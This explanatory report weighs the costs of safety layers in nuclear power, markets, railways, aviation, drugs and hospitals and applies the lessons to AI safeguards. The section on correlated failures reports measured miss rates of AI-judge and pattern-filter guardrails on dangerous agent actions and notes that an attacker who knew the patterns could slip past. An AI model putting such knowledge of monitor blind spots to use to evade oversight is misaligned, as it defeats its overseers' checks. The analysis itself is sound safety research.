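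Many of those trips were correct responses to real faults, so the fall mostly reflects plants that ran more smoothly. A fall achieved by making the protection less sensitive would be a bad sign. In 2014, the economist Catherine Hausman tested a related worry, that safety would decline at American reactors sold to companies that competed on the open power market and so had more to gain from avoiding downtime. She found no evidence of a decline, and some measures suggested that safety improved.

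The trip system itself failed in February 1983 at the Salem plant in New Jersey. An automatic signal should have opened two circuit breakers, either of which could have shut the reactor down. Both stuck, and an operator stopped the reactor by hand within about half a minute. The breakers were the same type and had been poorly maintained in the same way. If each had a 1 per cent chance of sticking and the failures were treated as independent, the chance of both sticking would be one in 10,000, which is far too low for two devices with the same defect.

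### Halting a stock market

American exchanges introduced market-wide halts, known as circuit breakers, after share prices fell by more than a fifth in one day in October 1987. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 per cent. Neither halt applies in the last 35 minutes of trading. A fall of 20 per cent at any time closes the market for the rest of the day.

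A halt gives traders time to check the news, find cash and look for mistakes, but people who need to sell at once bear the cost. A 15-minute halt takes up about 4 per cent of an American trading day, making it one of the cheapest stops in any industry. By contrast, American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX airliner for 20 months.

China introduced its own circuit breaker in January 2016. A 5 per cent move in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, prices fell through both limits. On 7 January they did so again, and the market closed within half an hour of opening, after roughly 15 minutes of trading. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

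The two limits were too close together. Once trading resumed after the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would close the market until the next day, so investors had a strong reason to sell immediately. In the American system, the first two limits are six points apart, and reaching the second halts trading for only another 15 minutes.

Economists call this rush to sell before a halt the magnet effect. In 1994, Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed that, in theory, traders who fear being locked in could sell earlier and so make the halt more likely. In a model that Hui Chen and colleagues published in 2024, prices similarly become more volatile as they approach the limit.

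Evidence of a magnet effect in real markets is mixed. In 2003, David Cho and colleagues studied the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which limited how far each share could move in a day. They found that prices sped up as they neared the upper limit, but found only weak signs of this near the lower one, where panic selling would show up. In 2007, David Abad and Roberto Pascual found no magnet effect in Spain, where a share that reached its limit went into a short auction instead of being frozen. Investors may have less reason to rush if they know they can soon trade again.

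Market-wide halts are rare, so there are few to study. The American breaker stopped trading four times in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and prices never fell to the 13 per cent limit. The exchanges' own review concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm, though nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without them. In China, the sell-off continued after the breaker was removed, and the main Shanghai index lost another 12 per cent by the end of January. The Chinese breaker probably made two bad days worse, but it didn't cause the wider decline.

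A deadline for pausing AI development could have a similar effect if companies rushed to start large training runs beforehand. The Chinese case suggests that people have less reason to rush before a short stop with a clear route to resuming than before a long one.

### Knight Capital's missing switch

Knight Capital's $440 million loss on 1 August 2012 began with an ordinary software update. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. That server still held a trading function Knight had stopped using years earlier, and the update switched it on. While handling 212 customer orders, the system made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. The Commission put the final loss at more than $460 million.

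Knight had several chances to limit the damage. Before the market opened, its system sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop trading. The firm also had no written procedure for such an emergency. While searching for the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made those servers malfunction too.

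A rule requiring brokers to have automatic limits had been in force for a year. The Commission fined Knight $12 million for breaking it, less than 3 per cent of what the firm had already lost. The loss nearly bankrupted the firm, which needed a $400 million rescue within days and merged with a rival the next year.

Exchanges then began to offer kill switches that cancel a firm's open orders and block new ones once its exposure passes a set limit. In 2014, the Commission adopted rules that require exchanges and other important trading systems to test their technology and report serious faults. Since 2018, the European Union has required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. A kill switch triggered by mistake can also cost a firm money, because the firm may be left holding shares whose price is falling.

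Srivastava and Sah estimate that better oversight, including a halt within five minutes, would have reduced Knight's loss by 83 per cent. They start with an assumed maximum loss of $500 million and a 0.9 chance that a failure causes harm. To make the formula produce the actual $440 million, they set the chance of failure at 0.98. They then assume that oversight would have lowered the chance of harm to 0.15:

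0.98 × 0.15 × $500 million = $74 million

The first problem is the 0.98 chance of failure. Srivastava and Sah treat one actual loss as if it were the expected loss, but one disaster shows little more than that the chance was above zero. A firm with a 98 per cent chance of failure at each update would have collapsed long before 2012.

The 83 per cent doesn't depend on that number. The chance of failure and the maximum loss appear in both the "before" and "after" figures, so they cancel out, leaving 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.9 = 83 per cent. Both remaining numbers are assumptions. Srivastava and Sah set the 0.9 equal to their own score for how automated the system was, and they justify the 0.15 only by saying that it goes in the expected direction. If they had assumed that oversight lowered the chance of harm to 0.45, the saving would have been 50 per cent. Because they assumed the effect of the switch,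 their estimate cannot be evidence for it.

The chance of failure still matters to a firm deciding whether to buy a switch. Srivastava and Sah suggest that oversight might cost $1 million to $5 million a year. On their other assumptions, it prevents 0.75 × $500 million = $375 million of expected loss for each failure. It therefore breaks even when the yearly chance of such a failure is about 0.3 per cent at the lower cost, or 1.3 per cent at the higher. A large trading firm could reasonably believe that its risk is that high, but this case for oversight is much weaker than one that assumes failure is nearly certain. Connecting the existing $2 million limit to the trading system would presumably have cost much less than $1 million.

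### Positive train control

Positive train control is an automatic brake for railways. A computer on the locomotive tracks the train's position and speed, receives signals and speed limits by radio, and calculates the train's stopping distance. If the driver doesn't slow down in time, the computer applies the brakes. The system can prevent trains from colliding, derailing because of speeding, or entering track where people are working.

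In September 2008, a commuter train in Chatsworth, California, passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The driver had been sending text messages. A month later, Congress required railroads to install positive train control by the end of 2015 on most main lines that carried passengers or the most toxic chemicals.

The Federal Railroad Administration published its estimate of the costs and benefits in 2010. The lower figures give less weight to costs and benefits in later years.

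| Over 20 years | Costs | Benefits | Costs per $1 of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future values discounted at 3 per cent a year | $13.2 billion | $674 million | $20 |
| Future values discounted at 7 per cent a year | $9.55 billion | $440 million | $22 |

Costs were high because railways had to equip thousands of locomotives and tens of thousands of miles of track, and one company's trains had to work on another's lines. The benefits were small because the accidents the system prevents are rare. The National Transportation Safety Board, which had urged railways to adopt such systems for decades, counted a little over 300 preventable deaths in about 50 years, or roughly six a year. At today's value of $14.2 million per death, preventing six deaths a year would be worth about $1.7 billion over 20 years, still a small fraction of the cost.

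The agency left possible business benefits, such as running trains closer together, out of its official figures because it considered them too uncertain. It also gave no weight to public anger about a disaster that existing technology could have prevented. But the agency did not have to show that the benefits justified the costs, because Congress had already decided the matter. US nuclear regulators likewise disregard cost when they consider a measure necessary for adequate protection.

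Railways missed the original deadline, and Congress extended it. Between 2013 and 2018, four passenger-train accidents that the system would have prevented killed 17 people. The worst, in Philadelphia in 2015, killed eight people and injured about 200 when a train took a curve at more than twice the speed limit. The operator, Amtrak, paid $265 million to settle claims. The Department of Transportation's method would value those eight deaths at $114 million, so counting only deaths would miss much of the loss.

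The system was operating on all the required lines, about 57,500 miles, by the end of 2020. From 2021 to 2024 there were no fatal passenger-train accidents of the kind it is meant to prevent. But there had been only four in the previous ten years, so even without the system there would have been about a 20 per cent chance of four years without one. It will take much longer to measure how many lives the system saves.

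Positive train control can't prevent derailments caused by damaged track or overheated wheel bearings, or collisions with cars at level crossings. Collisions at level crossings kill more than 200 people a year in the United States. Preventing one in ten of those deaths would save more than 20 lives a year, over three times the six deaths a year that the Board attributed to the lack of automatic braking.

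## How have regulators of other dangerous technologies weighed safety against cost?

Congress required American railways to install automatic brakes, although the estimated costs were about 20 times the benefits. Most regulators have less freedom than Congress and follow a set method for deciding when a safety measure is worth its cost.

### Nuclear power and the backfit rule

A backfit is a change that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) imposes on a plant or design it has already approved. The NRC's rule, eCFR's *§ 50.109 Backfitting*, requires a backfit to substantially increase the protection of the public or of national security, and requires that increase to justify the direct and indirect costs. The NRC can count lost output while the plant is shut and construction delays among those costs.

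Neither condition applies if a plant needs the change to comply with its licence or to provide "adequate protection", the minimum level of safety. If the change is needed for adequate protection, the NRC must order it whatever it costs, and can consider cost only when choosing which way to provide that protection.

To weigh radiation exposure against cost, the NRC puts a price on each person-rem avoided. A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and one person-rem is one rem to one person or a tenth of a rem to each of ten people. The price is the value of a statistical life multiplied by the risk of death per person-rem. In 1995, the NRC calculated this as $3 million × 0.00073 = $2,190 and rounded it to $2,000. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC and the Value of Life* drew attention to how low the $3 million was. A low value makes any new safety measure harder to justify. The NRC has since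 raised the value of a life to $9.0 million and the price to $5,200 per person-rem, both in 2014 dollars, which implies a risk of about 0.00058.

In 2012, a year after the Fukushima accident, staff at the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recommended filtered vents for American reactors with containments similar to those at Fukushima. In an emergency, operators can release pressure from a reactor's containment building through a vent, and a filter would trap much of the radioactive material. The staff called the filters a "cost-justified substantial safety enhancement". Power Magazine reported that the NRC put the cost at up to $15 million, while other estimates reached $30 million.

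The National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety of U.S. Nuclear Plants* (2014) quotes an estimate by Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff that an accident at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania would cause a total dose of 530,000 person-rem within 50 miles. The report's table assumes that a reactor has 25 years left to run and a one in 50,000 chance of such an accident each year. The report also says the Fukushima accident may cost more than $200 billion in total.

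| What the calculation counts | Loss per accident | Expected loss over 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation dose at $2,000 per person-rem | $1.06 billion | $530,000 |
| Radiation dose at $5,200 per person-rem | $2.76 billion | $1.4 million |
| All losses, if they equal Fukushima's | $200 billion | $100 million |

A $15 million filter fails the test if only the dose counts, even if it stops all the radiation. If every loss counts, it needs to prevent only 15 per cent of them to pass. But a filter can't prevent some of those losses, such as the cost of dismantling a wrecked reactor, so the true answer is somewhere between the rows.

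In the staff's own analysis, the measurable benefits also fell short of the cost. The staff relied partly on qualitative arguments, such as the importance of containment as the last barrier to a release. NRC guidance allows such arguments, but the commissioners asked the staff for earlier cases in which the NRC had accepted them despite unfavourable numbers. In March 2013, according to the campaign group Beyond Nuclear (2014), a majority of the commissioners rejected the filters and ordered stronger vents without them. The commissioners also stopped work on a wider filtering rule in August 2015, according to an NRC page reproduced in *Hardened Vents and Filtration* (Michele Kearney's Nuclear Wire, 2017).

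### The NRC's overhaul

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale, including by setting "stringent thresholds" for demanding changes to a reactor's design once construction has begun. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (July 2026) proposes such thresholds for reactors that use a certified design or come from a licensed factory. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) notes that, under the proposal, the NRC could no longer change a certified design just to make plants more alike. The NRC expects the package to save $1.86 billion, or $802 million with future savings discounted at 7 per cent a year. The two conditions for backfits at existing plants were still in force in July 2026.

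A second NRC proposal would end the requirement that plants, hospitals and laboratories keep everyday radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" even when they are already below the legal limit. It would instead require extra precautions only as doses pass set thresholds. Kriha, Hill and Craddock (2026), in *NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework*, explain that an operator could justify leaving out a precaution by comparing its cost with the value of the dose it would avoid, for example at $5,200 per person-rem.

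That price is more than a decade old. The Department of Transportation now values a life at $14.2 million, which would raise the price to about $8,200 per person-rem under the same formula. A $70,000 shield that avoids ten person-rem would fail the test at the older price but pass at the newer one.

The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the agency was "just removing the ambiguity" and that the dose limits would not change, as McDermott (2026) reports in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*. Critics reply that doses could rise towards those limits. In the Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), former Environmental Protection Agency staff object that the NRC has not estimated the additional disease and death, and calculate that industry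 would save only about $560 a year per licence. The NRC's draft analysis lists higher exposure among the benefits and describes the health effects as of "unknown magnitude" but probably minimal.

The NRC estimates total savings of about $10.5 million a year for industry and regulators. At the price the NRC itself puts on radiation dose, an increase of about 2,000 person-rem a year would cancel out those savings. That is 0.12 person-rem for each of roughly 17,000 licences.

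The overhaul also affects an oversight board, the NRC's independent committee of reactor safety experts. Under a rule published in November 2026, the committee would review only what the law requires and could no longer recommend new rules. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) puts the saving at about $390,000 a year. A large reactor loses more than twice that in one day offline, so the work the committee would give up would pay for itself if it prevented one such day every two and a half years.

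### British industrial safety and gross disproportion

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Safety engineers usually call this reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable". The test comes from a 1949 case about a miner who died when an underground roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if the money, time or trouble it requires is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

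Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) gives the example of a chemical plant with a one in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. HSE values the expected harm over the plant's remaining 25 years at about £9,300. It multiplies this by ten because an explosion would be so serious, and concludes that spending more than about £93,000 to remove the risk would not be reasonably practicable, though spending less might be.

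The law does not set the size of the multiplier. HSE guidance cites figures from the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear plant, which were up to three for risks to workers, two for low risks to the public and ten for high ones. Economists object that any multiplier above one makes firms spend money that could save more lives elsewhere. The European Commission, by contrast, argued at the European Court of Justice that British law was too lenient because it let employers consider cost at all, but the court rejected that argument in 2007.

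Suppose a new leak barrier would cost a plant $5 million and prevent harm worth $2 million. Under the American backfit rule, the regulator could not require it, because the benefit doesn't justify the cost. Under the British rule, with a multiplier of three, the plant would have to install the barrier unless it cost more than $6 million. The rules can also differ on cheap measures. If a better alarm cost $20,000 and prevented $50,000 of harm, a British plant would have to buy it, but the NRC might be unable to order it because the gain is too small to count as substantial.

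The burden of proof also differs. The NRC must do an analysis before it can impose a backfit, whereas in a British prosecution the employer must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

The example gives both countries the same value for harm, but in reality their values are far apart.

| Agency | Value of preventing one death | Price year |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Transportation | $14.2 million | 2025 |
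| NRC | $9.0 million | 2014 |
| EPA | $7.4 million | 2006 |
| HSE | £1.3 million | 2003 |

Adjusted for inflation, the American figures are roughly $12 million to $14 million and the British figure is about $3 million. A British firm must therefore spend up to about $9 million to prevent one expected death if the multiplier is three, which is less than the American agencies' values, and up to about $30 million if it is ten. The British rule is stricter in form, but whether it is stricter in practice depends on the multiplier.

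### Cockpit doors and air marshals

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States strengthened airliner cockpit doors and greatly expanded its force of armed air marshals. In 2008, the engineer Mark Stewart and the political scientist John Mueller compared the two measures. They assumed that, without the new security, an attack on the scale of 2001 would happen once every ten years and kill about 3,000 people, an average of 300 deaths a year.

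Stewart and Mueller estimated that cockpit doors cost $40 million a year and reduce the risk by about 17 per cent, which saves 50 lives a year at $800,000 each. They estimated that air marshals, who cost $900 million a year, reduce the risk by only 1.7 per cent, because marshals travel on few flights and passengers and crew would now fight back. That saves five lives a year at $180 million each.

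The cost per life depends directly on the assumed attack rate.

| Attacks without the new security | Doors, cost per life saved | Air marshals, cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| One a year | $80,000 | $18 million |
| One every 10 years | $800,000 | $180 million |
| One every 100 years | $8 million | $1.8 billion |

At $14.2 million per life, the doors are worth their cost if there would otherwise be at least one attack every 178 years. The marshals are worth theirs only if there would otherwise be one about every nine and a half months. Nobody knows the true rate, but few people would put it as high as the second figure, so the comparison is useful even without a good forecast.

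The percentages are the weaker inputs, because they are the researchers' judgements. Marshals may also deter attacks that no one hears about. The table counts only deaths. If each attack also did enough economic damage to bring the total loss to $100 billion, one attack every ten years would mean an expected loss of $10 billion a year. The marshals would then avert $167 million a year, still less than they cost. They would break even if they reduced the risk by 9 per cent, about half as much as the doors do.

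### Approving a bad drug or delaying a good one

A medicines regulator can approve a drug that harms people, or delay one that would have saved lives. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues estimated in 2005 that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

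Patients who die waiting for a drug are hard to count, but a change in the FDA's funding made an estimate possible. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that allow the agency to hire more reviewers and work to deadlines. In 2008, Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that the faster approvals had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. As an extreme upper limit, they put the loss from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons at 56,000 years. Subtracting that loss from the lowest estimate of the benefit still leaves a gain of 84,000 years.

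Drug withdrawals reflect only the dangers that someone noticed. In the same year, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs, although FDA staff disputed their data. Philipson's result also concerns faster reviews of the same evidence, so it supports hiring reviewers but is little help in deciding whether the FDA should accept weaker trials.

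The standard of evidence for drugs involves the same two errors. By convention, a trial may have at most a 2.5 per cent chance of making a useless drug look effective. In 2019, Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated which threshold would do patients the least harm overall. By their calculation, the usual threshold is far too strict for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few treatments. The best threshold for that disease was about 24 to 28 per cent. The usual threshold is slightly too lax for prostate cancer, where the best was 1.2 to 1.5 per cent. Critics of looser standards worry that companies would have less reason to run large trials, and that doctors would prescribe more drugs that don't work.

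### The price of a year of life

The cost of saving a year of life varies widely from one safety measure to another. In 1995, Tammy Tengs and colleagues collected cost estimates for more than 500 life-saving measures in the United States, from vaccinations to limits on factory emissions. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion for each year of life saved.

| Type of measure | Median cost per year of life saved (1993 dollars) |
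|---|---|
| Medical care | $19,000 |
| Preventing injuries | $48,000 |
| Controlling toxic substances | $2,800,000 |
| All measures | $42,000 |

At those medians, $1 million buys about 53 years of life through medical care and about four months through controls on toxic substances. Tengs and John Graham then examined 185 of the measures, which they estimated cost the country $21.4 billion a year. They calculated that spending the same money on the most cost-effective ones would save about 60,000 more lives a year. Graham called the failure to do so "statistical murder", and opponents of regulation repeated the 60,000 figure for years.

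Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor, and Frank Ackerman, an economist, attacked this use of the research in 2002. They pointed out that most of the environmental measures among the 185 had never taken effect, so cancelling them would free no money for vaccinations. Repealing a rule that is in effect does save money, but the savings go to the companies that were paying for it, and they are unlikely to spend it on hospitals.

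They also objected that a cost per year of life leaves out a rule's other benefits. A limit on a toxic chemical may prevent nonfatal illness and protect wildlife, but the measure compares its whole cost with only the few deaths it prevents. Discounting future benefits makes such rules look even worse, because cancers appear decades after exposure.

These objections seriously weaken the claim about 60,000 lives. They weaken the original finding less, because omitted benefits are unlikely to explain every gap between measures whose costs differ by a factor of thousands. A regulator can still use such a list to look for cheap measures it has overlooked.

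### Do forecasts of regulatory costs come true?

Opponents of a rule often predict ruinous costs, and supporters reply that such predictions are usually wrong. Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson tested that reply in 2000 by comparing cost forecasts for 28 rules, mostly on the environment and workplace safety, with later estimates. The forecast total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for three.

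Total costs for rules from the EPA and the workplace safety agency came out lower than forecast largely because the rules achieved less than expected. Some firms did not comply, and others had less pollution to remove than officials had thought. The forecast cost per unit, such as per ton of pollution removed, was often accurate, and overestimates were about as common as underestimates. If a rule reaches half as many factories as planned, its cost falls by half, but much of its benefit is lost too.

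Costs per unit turned out lower than forecast when a rule let firms choose how to comply. The 1990 law on acid rain let power plants trade permits to emit sulphur dioxide. In the mid-1990s a permit for one ton sold for roughly $100 to $200, well below most forecasts. Trading helped lower costs, but so did cheaper rail transport for low-sulphur coal, which would have reduced emissions anyway.

In 2006, Harrington examined a larger set of 61 rules and found that forecasts tended to overestimate both costs and benefits, with no clear bias in the ratio between them. A 2014 EPA review found signs that several cost forecasts had been too high, but it covered only a handful of rules and had poor data on what firms actually spent.

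This record is some reason to doubt the highest cost forecasts for AI laws, but not to assume that the laws will be cheap. It also covers only rules that someone went back to check, which may not be typical. Governments could make the costs of AI laws easier to check by asking a sample of companies to record their hours and fees from the first day.

### What carries over to AI

A reactor's design can stay much the same for decades, so a $15 million filter on a plant with 25 years left costs $600,000 a year. A developer that spends $15 million on a safeguard for one AI model may replace the model within a year, and must recover the whole sum in that time unless the safeguard also works on the next model. Evidence about the safeguard may also stop applying when the model is replaced, whereas a drug trial remains informative for as long as doctors prescribe the drug.

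Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of a rare accident by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, which plants have recorded for decades. A language model has no such parts with known failure rates, and its attackers change their methods. In that respect, AI is closest to aviation security. An analyst may have to settle for calculating how often failures would have to happen for a safeguard to be worth its cost, as with cockpit doors.

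Agencies can apply their usual value of a statistical life to a death caused by AI, but estimating the number of deaths is harder. The NRC has an estimate of deaths per person-rem of radiation, though scientists dispute it at low doses, but there is no accepted estimate of deaths per successful jailbreak. There is also no standard dollar value for a false accusation of fraud or an election influenced by a deepfake.

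The medical approach to the two errors needs less data. A developer can set a strict threshold where a wrong answer could help kill many people and a loose one where a refusal does more harm than an answer. It can also release a model to a small group first, as companies test a drug on a few hundred people before selling it to millions. But a trial of that size would miss a misuse that only one user in a million attempts.

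The burden of proof may matter most. Under a rule like the NRC's, a regulator that wanted AI companies to add a safety layer would have to show a substantial gain, which it usually could not do without failure data. The British rule would instead require the company to show that the layer's cost was grossly disproportionate, so the lack of data would count against the company. HSE normally starts from good practice, meaning the precautions that similar firms already take. An AI regulator could likewise treat filters or a staffed shutdown mechanism as good practice and ask any company that left them out to explain why. The largest developers would then strongly influence what counts as good practice, and could set it at a level that suits them or that smaller rivals cannot afford.

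## When does another layer make a system less safe?

An added safety layer usually does no harm, as regulators assume when they make one standard practice, but it can cause the accident it was meant to prevent. A more common problem is that the layer adds little protection, but people take risks as though it added a lot.

### Filters that miss the same things

In the earlier two-filter example, the filters fail independently. Each catches 90 per cent of harmful requests, so together they miss 1 per cent. If they instead miss many of the same requests, and the second catches only 20 per cent of what the first missed, together they miss 8 per cent. The second filter still costs $1,800 a day but stops 0.2 harmful requests a day instead of 0.9, which raises its cost per harmful request stopped from $2,000 to $9,000.

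The more layers a system has, the more it matters whether they fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time. All ten fail at once in only one case in 10 billion if their failures are independent, but if they always fail together, using ten is no safer than using one.

*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes how Europe's first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996. Its guidance software produced a number too large for the computer to handle, and the computer shut down. The backup computer was identical and shut down within milliseconds for the same reason.

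*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often guardrails fail together by testing five of them on 560 proposed agent actions that they should have blocked. Four of the guardrails were AI judges, language models that read an action and decide whether to allow it. The fifth was a conventional filter that compares the action's text with 174 fixed patterns.

| Pair of guardrails | Each misses alone | Both would miss if independent | Both actually missed |
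|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Pattern filter and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The second judge caught only about half of what the first missed, whereas the pattern filter caught 88 per cent. At filter B's price, each extra harmful request stopped would cost $3,600 with the second judge and about $2,050 with the pattern filter.

The pattern filter's advantage has limits. It missed 53 per cent of 87 dangerous actions from areas its rules did not cover well, such as cloud services. Nobody in the test was trying to evade the guardrails, and an attacker who knew the patterns could write dangerous commands that did not match them.

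Larger panels of AI judges have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth depends on its size, k, and on the average correlation between its members' errors, r:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 between them are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, and adding more similar judges would never raise that above about 2.6. On one set of questions, the majority was right 77.7 per cent of the time and the best single judge 84.2 per cent, so the full panel did worse than that judge alone.

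Other panels have done better. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth only 2.6 independent votes but still outperformed every individual judge. So a panel can be useful even if it is much less reliable than its size suggests.

Models' errors may overlap more as the models improve. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when the models came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend.

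If any one filter can block a request, adding a second with the same blind spots wastes money and may add false alarms, but it doesn't let more harm through. The second filter becomes dangerous when someone relies on the 1 per cent figure and connects the system to something that would be unsafe at 8 per cent.

### Extra parts and extra people

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies are so complex, and their parts so closely linked, that serious accidents are bound to happen occasionally. Backups add parts that can interact in ways nobody foresaw. They also need sensors and software to switch them on when needed, and these can fail too. Perez applies Perrow's idea to AI agents and argues that the law should treat their failures as normal.

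Downer imagines an aircraft whose engines are far less reliable than real ones. Each has a one in ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The aircraft can fly on a single engine. With one engine, the chance of disaster is 10 per cent. A second engine lowers it to 2.8 per cent, because it usually takes both failing to bring the aircraft down. With four engines it rises to 3.9 per cent, because there are more engines that could explode. Boeing has made the same argument, with far smaller probabilities, for giving its 777 two engines.

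Adding people can also make a system less safe, partly because they respond to one another. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan warned that adding guards at American nuclear sites after the September 2001 attacks could make the sites less secure. One of the new guards might be working for the attackers. Guards might also leave the work to colleagues, which Sagan calls social shirking, and managers who feel protected might take more risks.

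Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan's result depends on how strong these effects are. In Sagan's shirking example, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for each guard added. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

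| Guards | Lose 15 points each time | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Nobody knows which column is closest to the truth. Bunn cites interviews suggesting that some nuclear plants overworked their guards and cut back on training as they expanded security. But some guards also said they would run from an attack because they were hopelessly outnumbered, and they might stay if they had more colleagues. A later simulation in *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) supported two of Sagan's three concerns, but it too was a model, not a record of real guards. Bunn recommends staging mock attacks to measure how well guard forces of different sizes perform.

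The strongest reply to Perrow and Sagan comes from studies of "high-reliability organisations". In the 1980s, Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied American aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets on a crowded deck with few serious accidents. They found that overlapping duties were one of the main reasons accidents were rare. Several people watch each landing, and even junior sailors can call a halt if they see danger.

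These crews train constantly and get immediate feedback, unlike a committee that reviews an AI system twice a year. The researchers also chose organisations with good records, so they could not see how often the same practices fail elsewhere. In his own 1993 study of American nuclear forces, Sagan found that false signals from safety devices and backup systems had nearly started nuclear wars.

### MCAS and the Boeing 737 MAX

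The Boeing 737 MAX's engines are larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, and they tend to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to counter this. When a sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down.

The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but its MCAS software used only one at a time. On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading made MCAS repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air plane until it crashed into the Java Sea. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed after a faulty reading triggered MCAS in the same way. The two crashes killed 346 people.

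The pilots had a shutdown mechanism, a pair of switches that cut power to the motor moving the tail. But their manual had not described MCAS before the first crash, and Boeing had assumed that crews would recognise the problem within seconds. The Ethiopian crew used the switches, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand. When they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

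Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, for 20 months in the United States. In January 2020, Boeing estimated its costs at more than $18 billion, including compensation to airlines. The US Department of Transportation's method would value the 346 deaths in the two crashes at $4.9 billion. The benefit of the grounding was the further crashes it prevented, so comparing these two sums doesn't show that it was excessive. After the first crash, the Federal Aviation Administration estimated that an uncorrected fleet could have about 15 more over its lifetime. If each killed as many people as the first two did on average, the loss of life would be valued at about $37 billion.

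A false activation of MCAS was far more dangerous than a missed one, which would only have left the pilots with an aircraft that handled a little differently. This favours requiring both sensors to agree before MCAS activates. As in process plants, that requirement makes false activations much rarer but missed ones more common.

Boeing's redesign follows that principle. MCAS now compares the two sensors, stays off if they disagree, and acts only once each time the nose rises too far. Regulators let the aircraft fly again with MCAS still installed, so they evidently blamed its original design rather than automatic protection itself. Automatic terrain warnings have prevented many crashes.

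A monitor that can freeze payments or disconnect a hospital's software has much more power to cause a disaster of this kind than a filter that can only refuse to answer. Its designers need to work out what happens if it acts on a false reading.

### Too many alarms

In 2014, Barbara Drew and colleagues published a month of data from the monitors in five intensive care units in San Francisco. Each bed produced an average of 187 audible alarms a day, about one every eight minutes. The researchers checked 12,671 alarms that warned of abnormal heart rhythms and found that 89 per cent were false.

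Staff who hear many false alarms become slower to respond, which is known as alarm fatigue. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at a children's hospital and reported in 2015 that the nurses responded more slowly after periods with many unnecessary alarms. The nurses may also have been busier at those times, so the study does not prove that the alarms slowed them down. The body that accredits American hospitals received reports of 80 deaths linked to alarms between 2009 and mid-2012, and alarm fatigue was a common factor.

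Hospitals can reduce the number of alarms cheaply. Boston Medical Center changed the default settings on one heart ward so that minor events no longer set off an alarm and serious ones required a response. Audible alarms fell by 89 per cent, and staff reported no harm from missed events. Removing most of the alarms probably made the ward safer.

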